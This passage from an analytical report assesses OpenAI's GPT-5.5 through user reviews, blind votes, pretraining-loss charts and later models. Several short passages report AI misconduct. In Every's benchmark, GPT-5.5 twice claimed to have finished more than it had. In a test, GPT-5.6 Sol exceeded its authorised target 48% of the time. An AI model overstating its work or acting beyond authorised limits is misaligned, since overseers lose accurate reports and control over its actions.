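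All these groups tested the finished model or a late version of it, so none could compare Spud directly with the base model behind GPT-5.4. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* comes a little closer to that comparison. It uses 43 benchmarks to estimate a 50% time horizon for models that must answer immediately, without written reasoning. The horizon is about three minutes for frontier models like GPT-5.5 and has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Because the estimate is for frontier models in general, it can't show whether Spud was better than the previous base model.

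## What users reported

Brockman expected people to give Spud jobs they had stopped using AI for, to spend less time explaining what they meant, and to find it more useful for everything else. Benchmarks can't show whether he was right, because their designers choose the tasks and usually write out the instructions in full. The evidence has to come from people who used GPT-5.5 for their own work, and the value of that evidence depends on who they were and who chose which accounts to publish.

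### The testers OpenAI quoted

OpenAI let nearly 200 partners try GPT-5.5 before the release and printed comments from a handful of testers in its announcement, all of them favourable. An engineer at NVIDIA said that losing access felt like having a limb amputated. These comments don't show what most partners thought, because OpenAI chose which ones to print. If nine in ten partners had been unimpressed, it would still have had about 20 enthusiasts to quote.

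Dan Shipper, who runs Every, a company that writes about AI and makes software with it, gave a more useful account. After an app he had launched went wrong, he spent days trying to fix it and finally had a top engineer on his team rewrite part of it. OpenAI says that when he got access to GPT-5.5, he tested whether it could start from the broken version and produce the kind of rewrite the engineer had chosen. GPT-5.4 could not, and GPT-5.5 could.

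This is better evidence than praise because the trial could have failed. Shipper had already spent days on the problem, which was a real one, and he could compare the answer with the engineer's rewrite. He also tried GPT-5.4 on the same problem. Without that comparison, a success would have shown only that current models can do such rewrites. But he tested only one problem and presumably knew which model he was using. He also knew the right answer, so he could easily have nudged the model towards it without meaning to.

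Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) appears to come from the same episode. It starts from the code of Proof, an app for editing documents together, whose repeated crashes cut users off from their work. Several parts of the program could each change what counted as the document, and a good rewrite would give one of them sole control and delete the others. Rewrites by human engineers scored 89 and 96 out of 100, while GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5.

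The details make Shipper's story less impressive. He had praised GPT-5.5 for its "serious conceptual clarity", but much of the concept in the scored run came from a competitor's model, Opus 4.7, which wrote the plan that GPT-5.5 carried out. The person supervising the run also had to challenge GPT-5.5 twice for claiming to have finished more than it had, which resembles what Apollo found with its impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 did well at simplifying the program (20 of 25 points) and badly at proving that the new version still worked (7 of 25). The benchmark can't confirm the comparison that made the original trial interesting, because Every gave each model different follow-up instructions, counted one run for each, and published no score for GPT-5.4.

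Most of the other accounts lack that comparison too. Pietro Schirano, chief executive of MagicPath, said GPT-5.5 merged two widely diverged versions of a program in one attempt, which took about 20 minutes. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, had GPT-5.5 Pro analyse the activity of nearly 28,000 genes in 62 samples and write a report that he said would have taken his team months. This is close to what Brockman predicted, because a lab might never start a job of that size by hand. But OpenAI doesn't say how GPT-5.4 Pro would have done on the same task. OpenAI's finance team used Codex to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. The team would have had to review the forms anyway, and OpenAI doesn't say which model the team used.

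### Reviews after the release

Independent reviewers were free to criticize the model, though several also had early access. Every's *Vibe Check* (2026), published on launch day, includes verdicts from five Every staff members. Katie Parrott, a writer, had not used ChatGPT for writing in almost a year and was now moving her work to GPT-5.5. Naveen Naidu, a programmer, had begun to trust Codex with many more kinds of work, including drafting replies to customers in his own style. Kieran Klaassen was less sure and wanted the model to be better at "filling in the blanks". Mike Taylor would use it for jobs he didn't want to supervise, but kept Opus 4.7 as his main model.

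Every also found that GPT-5.5 asked more questions, but OpenAI says in its system card that the model "asks for less guidance". Both could be right, since Every noticed the extra care mostly at the highest reasoning setting.

The developer behind the blog I Like Kill Nerds used GPT-5.5 in Codex for most of the day after its release and found that it felt "a lot like GPT-5.4". After a month of rumours about big model smell, the developer had expected a leap but saw only a polished version of the existing model. Still, the developer preferred it to Opus 4.7 because it picked up on unstated context and less often did something close to the request but slightly wrong. This is close to what Brockman had promised, even though the developer denied that there had been a leap. The price may have made the developer's verdict harsher, since the developer thought the output price had risen sixfold when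 it had only doubled.

Other reviewers explained why an improvement might be hard to notice. In *My GPT-5.5 Review*, on shumer.dev, Matt Shumer wrote that the model was definitely better at programming, but that the difference was often hard to feel because its predecessors were already so good. He thought the bigger change was in related skills such as design, where OpenAI's models had been weak. Improvement there would raise the floor of the model's abilities. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access, called GPT-5.5 "a big deal" in One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future*, though he found its abilities still uneven. He added that progress was harder to demonstrate quickly because models no longer failed familiar tests such as counting the letters in a word.

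Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gathered several dozen comments in *GPT 5.5 Capabilities and Reactions* (2026). He judged the feedback highly positive and described GPT-5.5 as GPT-5.4, "only more so". Some comments were about tasks GPT-5.4 had failed. Dominik Peters reported that GPT-5.5 now seemed to solve mathematical problems from many of his old conversations, though he still had to check the answers. Another user said it immediately fixed bugs that GPT-5.4 could not fix.

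The comments are much less favourable about how well GPT-5.5 understands what people mean, although Altman had written that it "gets what to do". One user found that it missed the point in obvious places where Claude would have understood. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed that it was "still mid at inferring intent" and took instructions too literally. Mowshowitz chose GPT-5.5 when he could specify a task exactly and Opus 4.7 when he wasn't sure what he wanted. Some people like a literal model. Daniel Litt recalled with pleasure asking GPT-5.2 for line-by-line comments on a draft and getting a comment on every line.

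These complaints don't quite refute Brockman's claim about context, because most of them compare GPT-5.5 with Claude, and he had promised an improvement on OpenAI's own models. A user called sdmat compared it with GPT-5.4 and reported better common sense and "big model smell" but less polished post-training. According to sdmat, the model could explain the right approach to a problem perfectly when asked, but often missed it when the same problem came up during a task. This would fit a first release on a new base, though sdmat couldn't examine the base separately.

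SemiAnalysis changed its working habits, which is stronger evidence than an opinion. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the firm says that before GPT-5.5 nearly all its engineers used Claude Code to start new software and to fix it. Afterwards, some still began with Claude but switched to Codex for hard problems. Others complained that Codex read short, careless instructions too literally. But these engineers had moved work from one company's AI to another's, whereas Brockman had predicted that people would hand over work they weren't using AI for at all. Parrott may also have moved work from another company's AI, since she compared GPT-5.5's drafts with those of Opus 4.7.

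Enthusiastic reviews are also common. Mowshowitz had titled his March collection *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, and GPT-5.4 probably had an older base model. His followers lean towards Claude, as he acknowledges. In a poll after GPT-5.5's release, they preferred Claude to GPT by roughly two to one, much as they had after GPT-5.4's release.

A change in default settings may also explain why some users were impressed. According to Every, GPT-5.5 reasons at medium effort by default, while GPT-5.4 defaulted to no reasoning. A developer who switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 without changing the setting would probably have seen better answers even if the two models were equally capable.

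### Blind votes

Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, rates models by having visitors enter a request and vote between two anonymous models' answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), GPT-5.5 joined the rankings on 27 April, at high reasoning effort. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that the model ranked seventh for text and ninth for web development that day, and was outside the top five on most of the site's rankings. Claude Opus models held most of the top places.

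These ranks are weak evidence of whether GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) shows GPT-5.4 in sixth place on 8 April, so GPT-5.5 seems to have ranked slightly lower. But competitors had released new models in the meantime, and a company can occupy several places with versions of one model, as Anthropic did with the top two on 8 April. By company, OpenAI ranked fourth for text on 12 May, according to an Arena post reproduced in traeai's *The top 5 labs in Text Arena rankings by category*.

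The ratings are more informative. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about 50 points more than GPT-5.4 in web development, so voters should prefer it in about 57% of direct contests. In mid-May, Arena (2026) rated Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.4 by 36 points on coding requests in its text ranking, which corresponds to 55% of contests. People comparing two leading models often disagree about which is better.

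GPT-5.5 took first place on Artificial Analysis's index and four days later came seventh in Arena's text vote. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of requests each ranking is based on. Arena (2026) describes its text ranking as a comparison of models for "everyday chat", and Brockman had told Kantrowitz that people might not feel the improvement where intelligence wasn't the limit.

Suppose one request in ten is hard enough to separate two models, and the smarter model wins 80% of the votes on those. If voters split evenly on the rest, it wins 53% of all votes, a lead of about 21 Elo points. But if voters slightly prefer the other model's style and choose it for 54% of the easy requests, the smarter model loses with just over 49%. Voters also can't reward accuracy they don't check, and few people who ask for a contract summary will read the contract before they vote.

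GPT-5.5's results by subject fit this explanation, since Arena's May post described the model as especially strong in mathematics and on expert-level requests. GPT-5.2's results also fit. In November, it was 13 places below GPT-5.1 in Arena's text ranking, with both models at high effort, although Epoch's index puts GPT-5.2 clearly ahead.

Brockman had also hoped for a higher floor, though, and everyday chat is a fair test of that. If GPT-5.5 had been unusually good at grasping what people meant, it should have won some votes from Claude even on simple requests. The ranking is mild evidence that it had no such advantage over its competitors.

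On 12 May, Arena began counting votes from ordinary conversations that it had turned into contests partway through. These conversations tend to involve longer and harder requests. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its maker's models had already been answering in the conversation. Arena adjusts its ratings for both biases.

In June, Arena launched Agent Arena, where people bring whole jobs, such as coding, research or preparing documents. Arena assigns the model at random, so people can't save their hardest work for the one they trust most. It then records, among other things, whether they approve the result, whether they praise it or complain, and whether corrections succeed. On 13 August, Arena (2026) reported a net improvement over the baseline of 8.9% for GPT-5.5 at its highest effort and 9.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model that cost more per task.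 GPT-5.5 was therefore competitive on long jobs, though these scores don't measure its advantage over GPT-5.4.

Agent Arena's steerability measure at first recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that needed no correction got no credit. Since 30 September, Arena has scored every reply it can judge. The measure now gives credit for getting a request right the first time, which is much closer to Brockman's claim about explaining less.

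### A fair test

A fair test of Brockman's qualitative claim would have started before the release. Researchers would have asked a few hundred people for jobs they had tried with GPT-5.4 and then abandoned, and saved the original requests and files. Once GPT-5.5 came out, they would have run both models on every job, with the same harness and reasoning effort, and returned the results without saying which model had produced each one.

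The old model needs a second attempt because its answers vary. If GPT-5.4 succeeds at a task 30% of the time, someone who failed once and gave up would have a 30% chance of succeeding by trying again with the same model. Peters' old mathematics conversations lack this check, so GPT-5.4 might also have solved some of those problems on a second attempt.

The researchers would also have to keep the original wording, even for a request as short as "same again for Leeds", because success after a paragraph of extra explanation wouldn't show that the model needs less explanation. They could count each person's corrections and ask whether the person would use the result. With 200 jobs, if GPT-5.4 succeeded on 20% at the second attempt and GPT-5.5 on 40%, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine percentage points, so luck would be unlikely to explain the gap.

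The same people would test the floor by submitting ordinary jobs that GPT-5.4 already did well. Testing only hard problems would miss faults like the one Aashish Reddy described in Mowshowitz's collection. When asked to help cut words from a text, GPT-5.5 sometimes replaced a phrase with another of the same length.

Brockman expected people's reliance on AI to change slowly, so the researchers would need to check what the participants were doing after two or three months. If the participants had gone back to doing the abandoned jobs themselves, Brockman would have been wrong about the change in use, even if GPT-5.5 had won the blind comparison.

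## Pretraining loss and the models that followed Spud

Benchmarks, blind votes and users' stories all concern GPT-5.5 as OpenAI sold it, after post-training had changed the base model. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a chart of how well the base models themselves predict text, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and one internal model. Pachocki admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stood, but he published them because he wanted AI companies to agree on safety limits based on this measure.

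### What the number means

The measure is log-perplexity, which engineers also call pretraining loss. The test takes a text that the model hasn't trained on and goes through it one token at a time. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the test records the probability, p, of the one that actually does. Log-perplexity, as Raschka explains, is the average of minus the natural logarithm of those probabilities. For a text of N tokens:

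log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0, and one that gave every correct token 50% would score 0.69. Because of the logarithm, giving a correct token a very low probability raises the score sharply. If a model gives one correct token 90% and the next 10%, the average probability is 50%, but its log-perplexity is 1.20, the same as if it had given both tokens 30%.

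According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki's post gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. With natural logarithms, the scores are in nats, and raising e to the power of minus the score gives a typical probability.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token | Chance of a typical ten-token line |
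|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 | 1 in 20,000 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Later model | 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 | 1 in 2,000 |

These small differences per token compound, so the later model is ten times as likely as GPT-3.5 to produce a line of ten typical tokens exactly as the programmer wrote it.

The bits column reflects Pachocki's description of pretraining as training a compressor. A program that can predict what comes next needs to store only the corrections to its predictions. A million tokens of this text would shrink to about 179 kilobytes using GPT-3.5's predictions, and to about 137 using the later model's.

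Pachocki doesn't name the 0.76 model, as Aubard (2026) notes in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, but he credits it with the first of OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities around 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability reaches about 50%. Nobody has a theory that links the two scales in advance. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said when the chart came out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

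### The test text

OpenAI measured pretraining loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026). Private code is a sensible choice because public text may be in some models' training data and not others'. But code is a narrow sample of what people write. Brockman had promised better understanding of what people mean, and predicting the next token of code tests that only indirectly.

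Newer models also train on more code. Toby Ord, a researcher who has criticised the chart, pointed out that this could lower their scores on code without making them better predictors in general. Ivanov tested open models for this problem using web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of scores rose and fell together, which is some evidence against the problem, but OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more sharply than the makers of those models did.

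In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the best public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on simple benchmarks because they saw no fair way to compare them by loss on one fixed text when their training data differed.

The way a model splits text into tokens also affects its score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new splitting scheme it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new scheme covered the same code with 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more text and be harder to guess, so a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Failing to correct for this could hide real progress between GPT-4 and later models. It would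 matter less for comparisons among models that all came after the change, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5.

OpenAI concedes that the sample is small. Ord suspects that the chart's shape is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Every model was tested on the same files, so a few unusually easy ones would lower all the scores and mostly not change the gaps between them. A subtler problem would be if OpenAI's own models had written part of the code, because later OpenAI models might predict that style especially well.

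### Level with GPT-4.5

GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, by Mowshowitz's reading of the chart. He also found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. (That doesn't settle whether GPT-5.2 had a new base, since a new base can be cheaper or better suited to later training without predicting code any better.)

Spud regained a level of code prediction that OpenAI had already reached with GPT-4.5, a model that was 14 months old when GPT-5.5 came out and that OpenAI had long since withdrawn from the API. This is an awkward result for a model that Brockman introduced with "maybe two years worth of research".

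For customers, though, the relevant comparison is with the models they were using. GPT-5.4 probably had the same base as GPT-5.2. If so, people who moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 got a base that was noticeably better at prediction and, unlike GPT-4.5's, had been through extensive reinforcement learning at OpenAI. Spud's tie with GPT-4.5 even gives some support to the talk of "big model smell", because GPT-4.5's researchers had described that quality and Spud matched their model on the measure it was built to improve.

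Better research can also mean reaching the same score with less computing, so the tie doesn't show that the two years of research came to nothing. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, they come to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 3.5 for every two. At that rate, a company could match a two-year-old model with less than a third of the computing.

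The largest runs in those experiments used only 10¹⁹ operations, while forum analysts estimate 8 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, so the factor may not hold for Spud. It is also unknown how much computing went into each base. If Spud used far less than GPT-4.5, the research made training more efficient. If it used as much, the research had little visible effect on this score and must have gone into something else, such as making the model cheaper to run. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same chart plotted against training computation, which would largely answer the question.

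### Whether Spud began the acceleration

Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's points, one for the earlier models and one for the later ones. Log-perplexity falls by 0.022 a year along the first line and by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast, along the second, which begins in February 2026. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and less than one at the second.

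They left the internal model out of the fit, so the steeper line doesn't depend on a system OpenAI had yet to release. But the chart has only 13 models, and OpenAI released about half a dozen numbered versions between February and November, so the steeper line is fitted to very few points. Moving one of them could change its slope a good deal.

The gentle slope of the first line is also misleading, because it averages an early drop and a long plateau rather than showing steady progress. GPT-4 came out only months after ChatGPT made GPT-3.5 famous, and it scored 0.08 lower. The scores of OpenAI's main models then hardly changed for almost three years, except for the short-lived GPT-4.5.

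The acceleration is surprising because, as Cotra and colleagues point out, standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Under those laws, each drop in loss of the same size takes more computing than the one before, so a company whose computing grows at a steady rate should see its curve flatten. If the curve steepens instead, the company must have sped up its spending or improved its methods or data, unless it is catching up after failing to use what it had.

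The last of these is the explanation gw (2026) offers in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips grew. It then solved its pretraining problems with Spud, applied the saved-up improvements, and used the spare chips for several larger runs in quick succession. gw puts five to six months between Spud and the base of GPT-6.2 Astra. This schedule is feasible, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw presents this as the ordinary explanation, which others should have to beat, without insisting that it is true.

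gw's explanation is a good one for a plateau followed by a steep fall, but it isn't independent support for Brockman. It relies partly on his remark about two years of research, so using the chart to confirm that remark would be circular.

The dates also fit less neatly than gw suggests. gw places Spud at about March 2026, next to the break in the lines, but Cotra and colleagues plot the models by release date, and GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April. The break is only where two fitted lines cross, so it needn't coincide with any model's release. If scores had stayed flat through December and first fallen with GPT-5.5, the lines could still have met in February.

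Mowshowitz, however, dates the renewed improvement from GPT-5.3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. If he is right, the fall started before OpenAI released Spud. GPT-5.3-Codex has the same price and knowledge cutoff as GPT-5.2, so an entirely new base is unlikely. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.2's base further on a lot of code before turning it into a coding model. That would improve its score on a test made of code, but perhaps much less on other text.

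Spud was therefore an early part of the acceleration, but probably not its beginning. It only matched GPT-4.5, so it can't account for the most dramatic part, the later scores below 0.8. Spud may have mattered more as practice. If OpenAI learned from it how to run pretraining reliably on its newest chips, the later bases benefited in a way the chart can't show.

gw's account also makes a prediction. Once OpenAI has caught up with its own research and its own chips, progress should slow towards the old pace. There is no sign of that so far, since Mowshowitz sees a further gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model. Pachocki expects the opposite of a slowdown, saying that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

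### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Brockman had called the first Spud release "an early version of what we have coming". When GPT-5.5 came out, he described it as "a beginning point" as well as a new class of intelligence, according to tokenfeed, a site that rewrites other outlets' news. Tokenfeed also reports, without attribution, that GPT-5.5 would be the foundation for a new generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o had been for OpenAI's o-series. In April, forum analysts likewise thought OpenAI had only started on reinforcement learning with this base and would get considerably stronger models from it within months.

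The main releases that followed were GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI has not confirmed that any of them uses Spud.

GPT-5.6 is the most likely of the later models to use the same base as GPT-5.5. It came out about three months after GPT-5.5, which left little time to pretrain a new base unless OpenAI had started before GPT-5.5's release. By September its main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. That was somewhat less than GPT-5.5 at launch, so the price doesn't suggest a larger model. GPT-5.6 also tended to guess, as GPT-5.5 did, with a hallucination rate of 92% on AA-Omniscience, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5. A shared base might well explain this similarity, but so might similar post-training.

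The evidence leans towards GPT-6 Astra having a new base. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "years of research and big bets" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Brockman had described Spud in similar terms five months earlier, which suggests that OpenAI often uses this language when it launches models and that it is weak evidence of a new base. The price is slightly stronger evidence. At $10 and $50, Astra cost two and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's prices are only loosely tied to model size.

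The loss figures help only with GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz calls the distance from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 "a huge leap", and GPT-5.5 had covered only as much of it as GPT-4.5 already had. Reinforcement learning can't explain the rest, because the chart measures base models before that stage. OpenAI must have either pretrained another base or continued pretraining Spud for so long that calling it the same base would mean little. gw guesses from the chart's labels that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same base, did OpenAI's best-known mathematical work.

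Brockman's forecast of better models to come held up very well on hard problems. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's score is for a second version of the tier, but the revised questions probably explain at most a small part of the rise. Astra also improved on operating a computer, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

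OpenAI also claims substantial improvements in understanding what users intend, which many users had found lacking in GPT-5.5. Its main evidence is about staying within limits. In a new test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without OpenAI's product safeguards, while Astra never did. The test only partly addresses the complaint, because a model can respect a boundary and still misread a vague request.

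Results from outside testing were more uneven. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both score 61 on the Intelligence Index. (GPT-5.5's 60 in April came from an earlier mix of tests, so it isn't comparable.) Astra scored six points higher than Sol on Humanity's Last Exam and did better on projects that last several simulated weeks. It scored two or three points lower on customer support for a bank, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. On professional tasks it was about 80 Elo points behind, so Sol should win about 61% of direct comparisons. On Artificial Analysis' coding index, Astra scored only two points higher than Sol but used a third as many tokens.

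Astra's largest improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was that it guessed less when it didn't know the answer. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%, down from Sol's 92%, while its share of correct answers rose by four points. A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer more often, but that alone would not normally raise its share of correct answers. Pretraining may therefore have improved Astra's knowledge, and post-training its judgement about when to decline, though Artificial Analysis tested only the finished models.

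These releases suggest that Brockman was right that GPT-5.5 was one step along the way, particularly in pretraining. He had said OpenAI would do more of every step, and within seven months it had base models that predicted its code far better than Spud did. Whether Spud was a "beginning point" remains uncertain. If GPT-5.6 used Spud, OpenAI built at least one stronger model on that base, but probably replaced it with another base within five months of its release. According to the analysts, GPT-4o's base had lasted about a year and a half.

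### What the measure leaves out

A low pretraining loss doesn't make a useful product, as GPT-4.5 showed. Loss also doesn't reflect some of the largest improvements in AI. Pachocki points out that letting a model reason step by step before it answers doesn't lower its perplexity. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. These scores seem to be on Epoch AI's index, though Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147. With either score, the gain is at least as large as the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

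Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning when he answered Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. In Lorica's summary, companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the delay to find better ways of training models. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, which likewise falls over time. The curve can't be used to compare Spud with a Claude model, because companies use different training data and split text into tokens differently.

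His remark about forecasting suggests that Brockman could have had a sound reason in April to expect a stronger model, even without seeing many results from the finished one. OpenAI would have known Spud's loss as soon as pretraining ended, before post-training had finished.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows that a very capable model can have an infinitely bad loss. A model that never wrote the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z. Minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single such token in the test text would make the model's loss infinite. OpenAI had no reason to manipulate Spud's loss this way months before anyone proposed a limit on perplexity. But the example shows that a mediocre loss, such as Spud's tie with GPT-4.5, is weak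 evidence against a model.

Larsen and colleagues are also unsure how much future progress in post-training depends on better base models. They find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Brockman had argued that better pretraining makes every later step easier. Both could be true, since a better base model can speed up progress in post-training without being necessary for it.

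### How much of a gain comes from the base

Ivanov's estimate is the best attempt so far to quantify the base model's share of progress. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a formula that predicts each one's score on Epoch's index from its base's loss and its release date. The formula accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores. If two models have bases with the same loss, it predicts that the one released a year later will score 6.9 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52% of progress that would continue if loss stopped improving.

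That leaves about 48% for better bases, but the formula doesn't fully separate the two effects. A company might choose pretraining data that help with practical tasks without lowering the loss. The formula would then attribute the improvement to the passage of time, even though it came from the base. It could also attribute gains from post-training to the base, because companies that can afford better bases can usually afford more post-training. The formula also adds the two effects, whereas Brockman said that the stages multiply.

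By this estimate, Spud made a modest contribution to GPT-5.5. The model scored 2.2 points higher than GPT-5.4 on Epoch's index and came out 49 days later. At 6.9 points a year, about 0.9 points would have come in any case, which leaves 1.3 points, or nearly three-fifths of the gain, for the new base.

Spud's share of the improvement could be much smaller, judging by OpenAI's earlier models. From GPT-4o to o3, scores rose at about 24 points a year over 11 months, with hardly any change in loss. At that rate, they would rise 3.2 points in 49 days, more than the whole difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. That rate is probably too high for 2026, because the first year of reasoning models was exceptional. But Ivanov warns that his own rate may not apply to closed models either, and Epoch's margins of error for the two scores overlap. Spud could plausibly account for anything from very little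 to somewhat more than half of the improvement.
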